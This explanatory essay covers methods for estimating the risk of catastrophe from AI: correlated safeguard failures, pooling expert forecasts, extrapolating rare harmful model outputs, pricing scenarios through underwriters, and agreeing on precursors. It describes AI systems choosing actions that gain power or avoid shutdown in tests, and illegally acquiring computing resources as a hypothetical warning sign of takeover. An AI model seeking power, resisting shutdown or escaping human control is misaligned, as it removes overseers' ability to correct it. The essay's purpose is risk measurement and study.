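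Dependence between stages can matter even more. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to be easy, so that each of four safeguards has a 10% chance of failing, or hard, so that each has a 90% chance. Any one safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing. Multiplying four of these gives 6.25%, but the true chance that all four fail is

(0.5 × 0.9⁴) + (0.5 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 33%

If one safeguard fails, that is evidence that the problem is hard, so the others are more likely to fail too. A careful forecaster would put the four probabilities of failure at 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, each conditional on the earlier failures, which multiply to 33%. Cappelen and colleagues ask for conditional probabilities of this kind, so their formula is correct, but people may answer each question as though the failures were independent.

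Safeguards can also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology had not stopped it. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. Bayesian networks can represent such links because they record how the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. Beard and colleagues rate them above fault trees for this reason, but when data is sparse the results depend heavily on the modeller's priors, and adding links means guessing more probabilities.

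Another problem is that combining several people's answers at each stage can give a different result from combining their overall estimates. Suppose three people estimate the chance that superintelligence arrives and the chance that it then causes extinction. One says 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 50% and 50%. Their overall estimates are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. But the median answer at each stage is 50%, and multiplying those medians gives 25%.

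### A distribution for every stage

One essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, written for a competition about the risk from AI, tried to keep the whole spread of opinion at each stage. It reports a survey of 42 people, using six stages adapted from a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each stage, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

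About half of the products were below 3%, and around one in twenty were 50% or more. A single low answer makes a product small, and high answers elsewhere cannot offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. The author summarised the results with the geometric mean of odds, which gave a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and concluded that people probably live in a low-risk world.

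A commenter calculated that the ordinary mean of the same products was 9.65%, and argued that this was the right number for betting. In one example, a person is equally likely to face a 1% or a 49% chance of winning. The overall chance of winning is 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Someone using 9% would turn down a bet that gains $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise, although it gains $5 on average.

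Such a person would also be open to a Dutch book. They would accept $0.09 for a ticket that pays $1 if they win. But they would pay $0.005 for a ticket that pays $1 only if they win and the chance was 1%, and $0.245 for one that pays $1 only if they win and the chance was 49%. Together, those two tickets pay exactly when the first one does. A bookmaker could buy the first for $0.09, sell the other two for $0.25, and keep $0.16 whatever happened.

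The essay's author replied that the distribution mattered more than any average, and that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool several people's forecasts. That fairly defends the number as a summary of opinion, but not as a probability to multiply by a loss. When a computer draws the answers independently, the ordinary mean of the products equals the product of the average answers, apart from sampling error. The spread of opinion therefore doesn't lower the expected risk, and the fall from 9.65% to 1.6% comes entirely from the choice of average.

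Drawing each answer separately at random also loses any connection between one person's answers. Someone who expects AI to be hard to align may well expect it to be hard to contain too. Suppose one person gives a probability of 90% for each of two stages and another gives 10% for each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 25%.

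Evidence on whether people could stop a misbehaving AI that had already gained some power may be the most useful to look for, because this stage of losing control best separated low-risk results from high-risk ones. Respondents who called themselves experts gave people about a three in four chance of failing, while the others gave roughly even odds.

### Extrapolating from a model's worst answers

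Developers can measure some parts of the risk directly. A company may test a language model on a few thousand queries, then release it to people who send billions. A failure too rare to appear in the test can then be almost certain to occur. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict rare harmful answers. A model's answers vary at random, so even a query that it nearly always refuses has some small probability of producing a harmful answer. They estimated this probability for every query in a test, then looked at how the highest values grew with the number of queries.

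1. For each query, calculate −ln p, which is smaller for more dangerous queries.
2. Take the ten most dangerous queries in the test and see how quickly −ln p falls as queries become rarer. In many cases, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies −ln p by about the same factor.
3. Assume that this factor stays the same, and extend the trend to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose that p is 0.01% for a query at the edge of the most dangerous 1 in 100, and 0.1% at the edge of the most dangerous 1 in 1,000. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 6.9, so this tenfold step in rarity multiplies −ln p by 0.75. If the pattern continues, the next two values are 5.2 and 3.9, and p would be about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

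Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. They also gave a model many different sets of instructions and had it choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, protect it from shutdown or copy it elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing that action were off by about 5 percentage points on average.

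These are good results for forecasts of rare events, and developers could check such forecasts as a model's use grew. But the longest extrapolation covered a factor of 1,000, and real use can exceed a test by much more. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Attackers change methods when one fails, so the queries that matter most may be unlike any in the test.

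The method also measures only what a model writes or chooses. For a dangerous answer to cause a catastrophe, someone has to act on it and succeed, and police and doctors have to fail to limit the harm. A model that chooses to gain power in a multiple-choice question may not be able to do so in the world. The extrapolation could supply one number near the bottom of a fault tree, but not the numbers above it.

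### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues, who want insurance underwriters to price hypothetical disasters, offer a way to study those later steps. They sort possible events into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Someone who learns only from experience uses just the last group. Writing scenarios moves events from the first group to the second, and underwriters then assign numbers to them.

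Insurers use this calculation for ordinary disasters. If events arrive at random at a steady rate, the expected loss in a year is the rate times the average loss. Suppose one AI scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of costing $1 trillion, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $20 trillion. Together they add $3 billion a year to the expected loss. An estimate based only on past events would put the expected loss from both at zero, because neither has happened.

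Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This makes sense, because a person who has spent weeks making a disaster convincing is poorly placed to judge how unlikely it is. They also want the stories to explain what causes each step and what could stop it. An underwriter can then see when a frightening story depends on several unlikely events, so the exercise can lower an estimate as well as raise it.

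Underwriters who price hurricane insurance can check their estimates against decades of claims, but they would have no such claims for an AI takeover. Using underwriters who are independent of the scenario writers would keep the writers' enthusiasm out of the estimates, but it wouldn't supply the missing data. Adding up the estimates for all the written scenarios also leaves out the scenarios nobody has thought of, and nobody can tell from the list how much risk is missing.

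### Precursors agreed in advance

The LessWrong essay that argued that the evidence doesn't support any single probability of doom recommended that people on opposing sides agree in advance on precursors, which are observable events that would have to happen before a catastrophe. Its example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human help.

Ann and Ben, who put the probability of catastrophe at 72% and 19%, could use this example by setting a deadline and agreeing how likely the event is by then under each framework. Suppose they settle on 30% under the pessimistic framework H and 3% under the optimistic framework L. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 30/3, so each multiplies their odds on H by 10. If it doesn't, the ratio is 70/97, and each multiplies their odds by 0.72.

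| | Ann's probability of catastrophe | Ben's probability of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline | 72% | 19% | 53 points |
| The AI acquires the resources | 88% | 65% | 23 points |
| It does not | 67% | 15% | 52 points |

If the event happened, Ann's and Ben's estimates would move much closer together. If it didn't, they would barely change, because the event is unlikely by the deadline even if H is true. The absence of several precursors would have a larger effect. If five independent ones with the same probabilities all failed to happen, Ann's estimate would be 40% and Ben's 5%. The participants in the adversarial collaboration expected the answer to even one of their best questions to bring them only slightly closer, so a useful list would probably have to be long.

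Agreeing in advance prevents people from explaining a result away. Without an agreement, Ben could call the theft good news afterward because it would frighten governments into acting. If he believed that, he should say so beforehand, and he and Ann should look for another precursor. The agreement also commits Ann to lowering her estimate if the theft doesn't happen. If she would raise it after a theft but keep it at 72% otherwise, her forecasts would be incoherent.

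If the theft were the only route to catastrophe, its probability would also be an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Nobody can observe in advance how often such a theft would lead to catastrophe.

### The missing data

| Input | Best available method | Missing data |
|---|---|---|
| How often a given model produces dangerous output | Extrapolation from the worst results in a test | The queries that attackers will invent |
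| When AI becomes powerful enough to take control | Forecasts of nearer milestones, scored as they resolve | The level of ability that a takeover requires |
| Whether safeguards fail together | A Bayesian network that links the failures | Failure records for systems more capable than their supervisors |
| Whether governments would ban or slow development | Structured expert judgement | Comparable bans on a technology this valuable |
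| How a dangerous act becomes a catastrophe | Detailed scenarios, priced by independent underwriters | Past cases or insurance claims |
| How many people would survive | Research on what happens after a collapse | Any global collapse from which to learn |
| How far a warning sign should change an estimate | Likelihood ratios agreed in advance | Cases where a similar sign did or did not lead to disaster |
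| Routes to disaster or survival that nobody has listed | Repeated scenario writing by different teams | The size of what remains unimagined |
| How much a policy lowers the risk | The same staged model, run with and without the policy | Evidence of the policy's effect on each stage |
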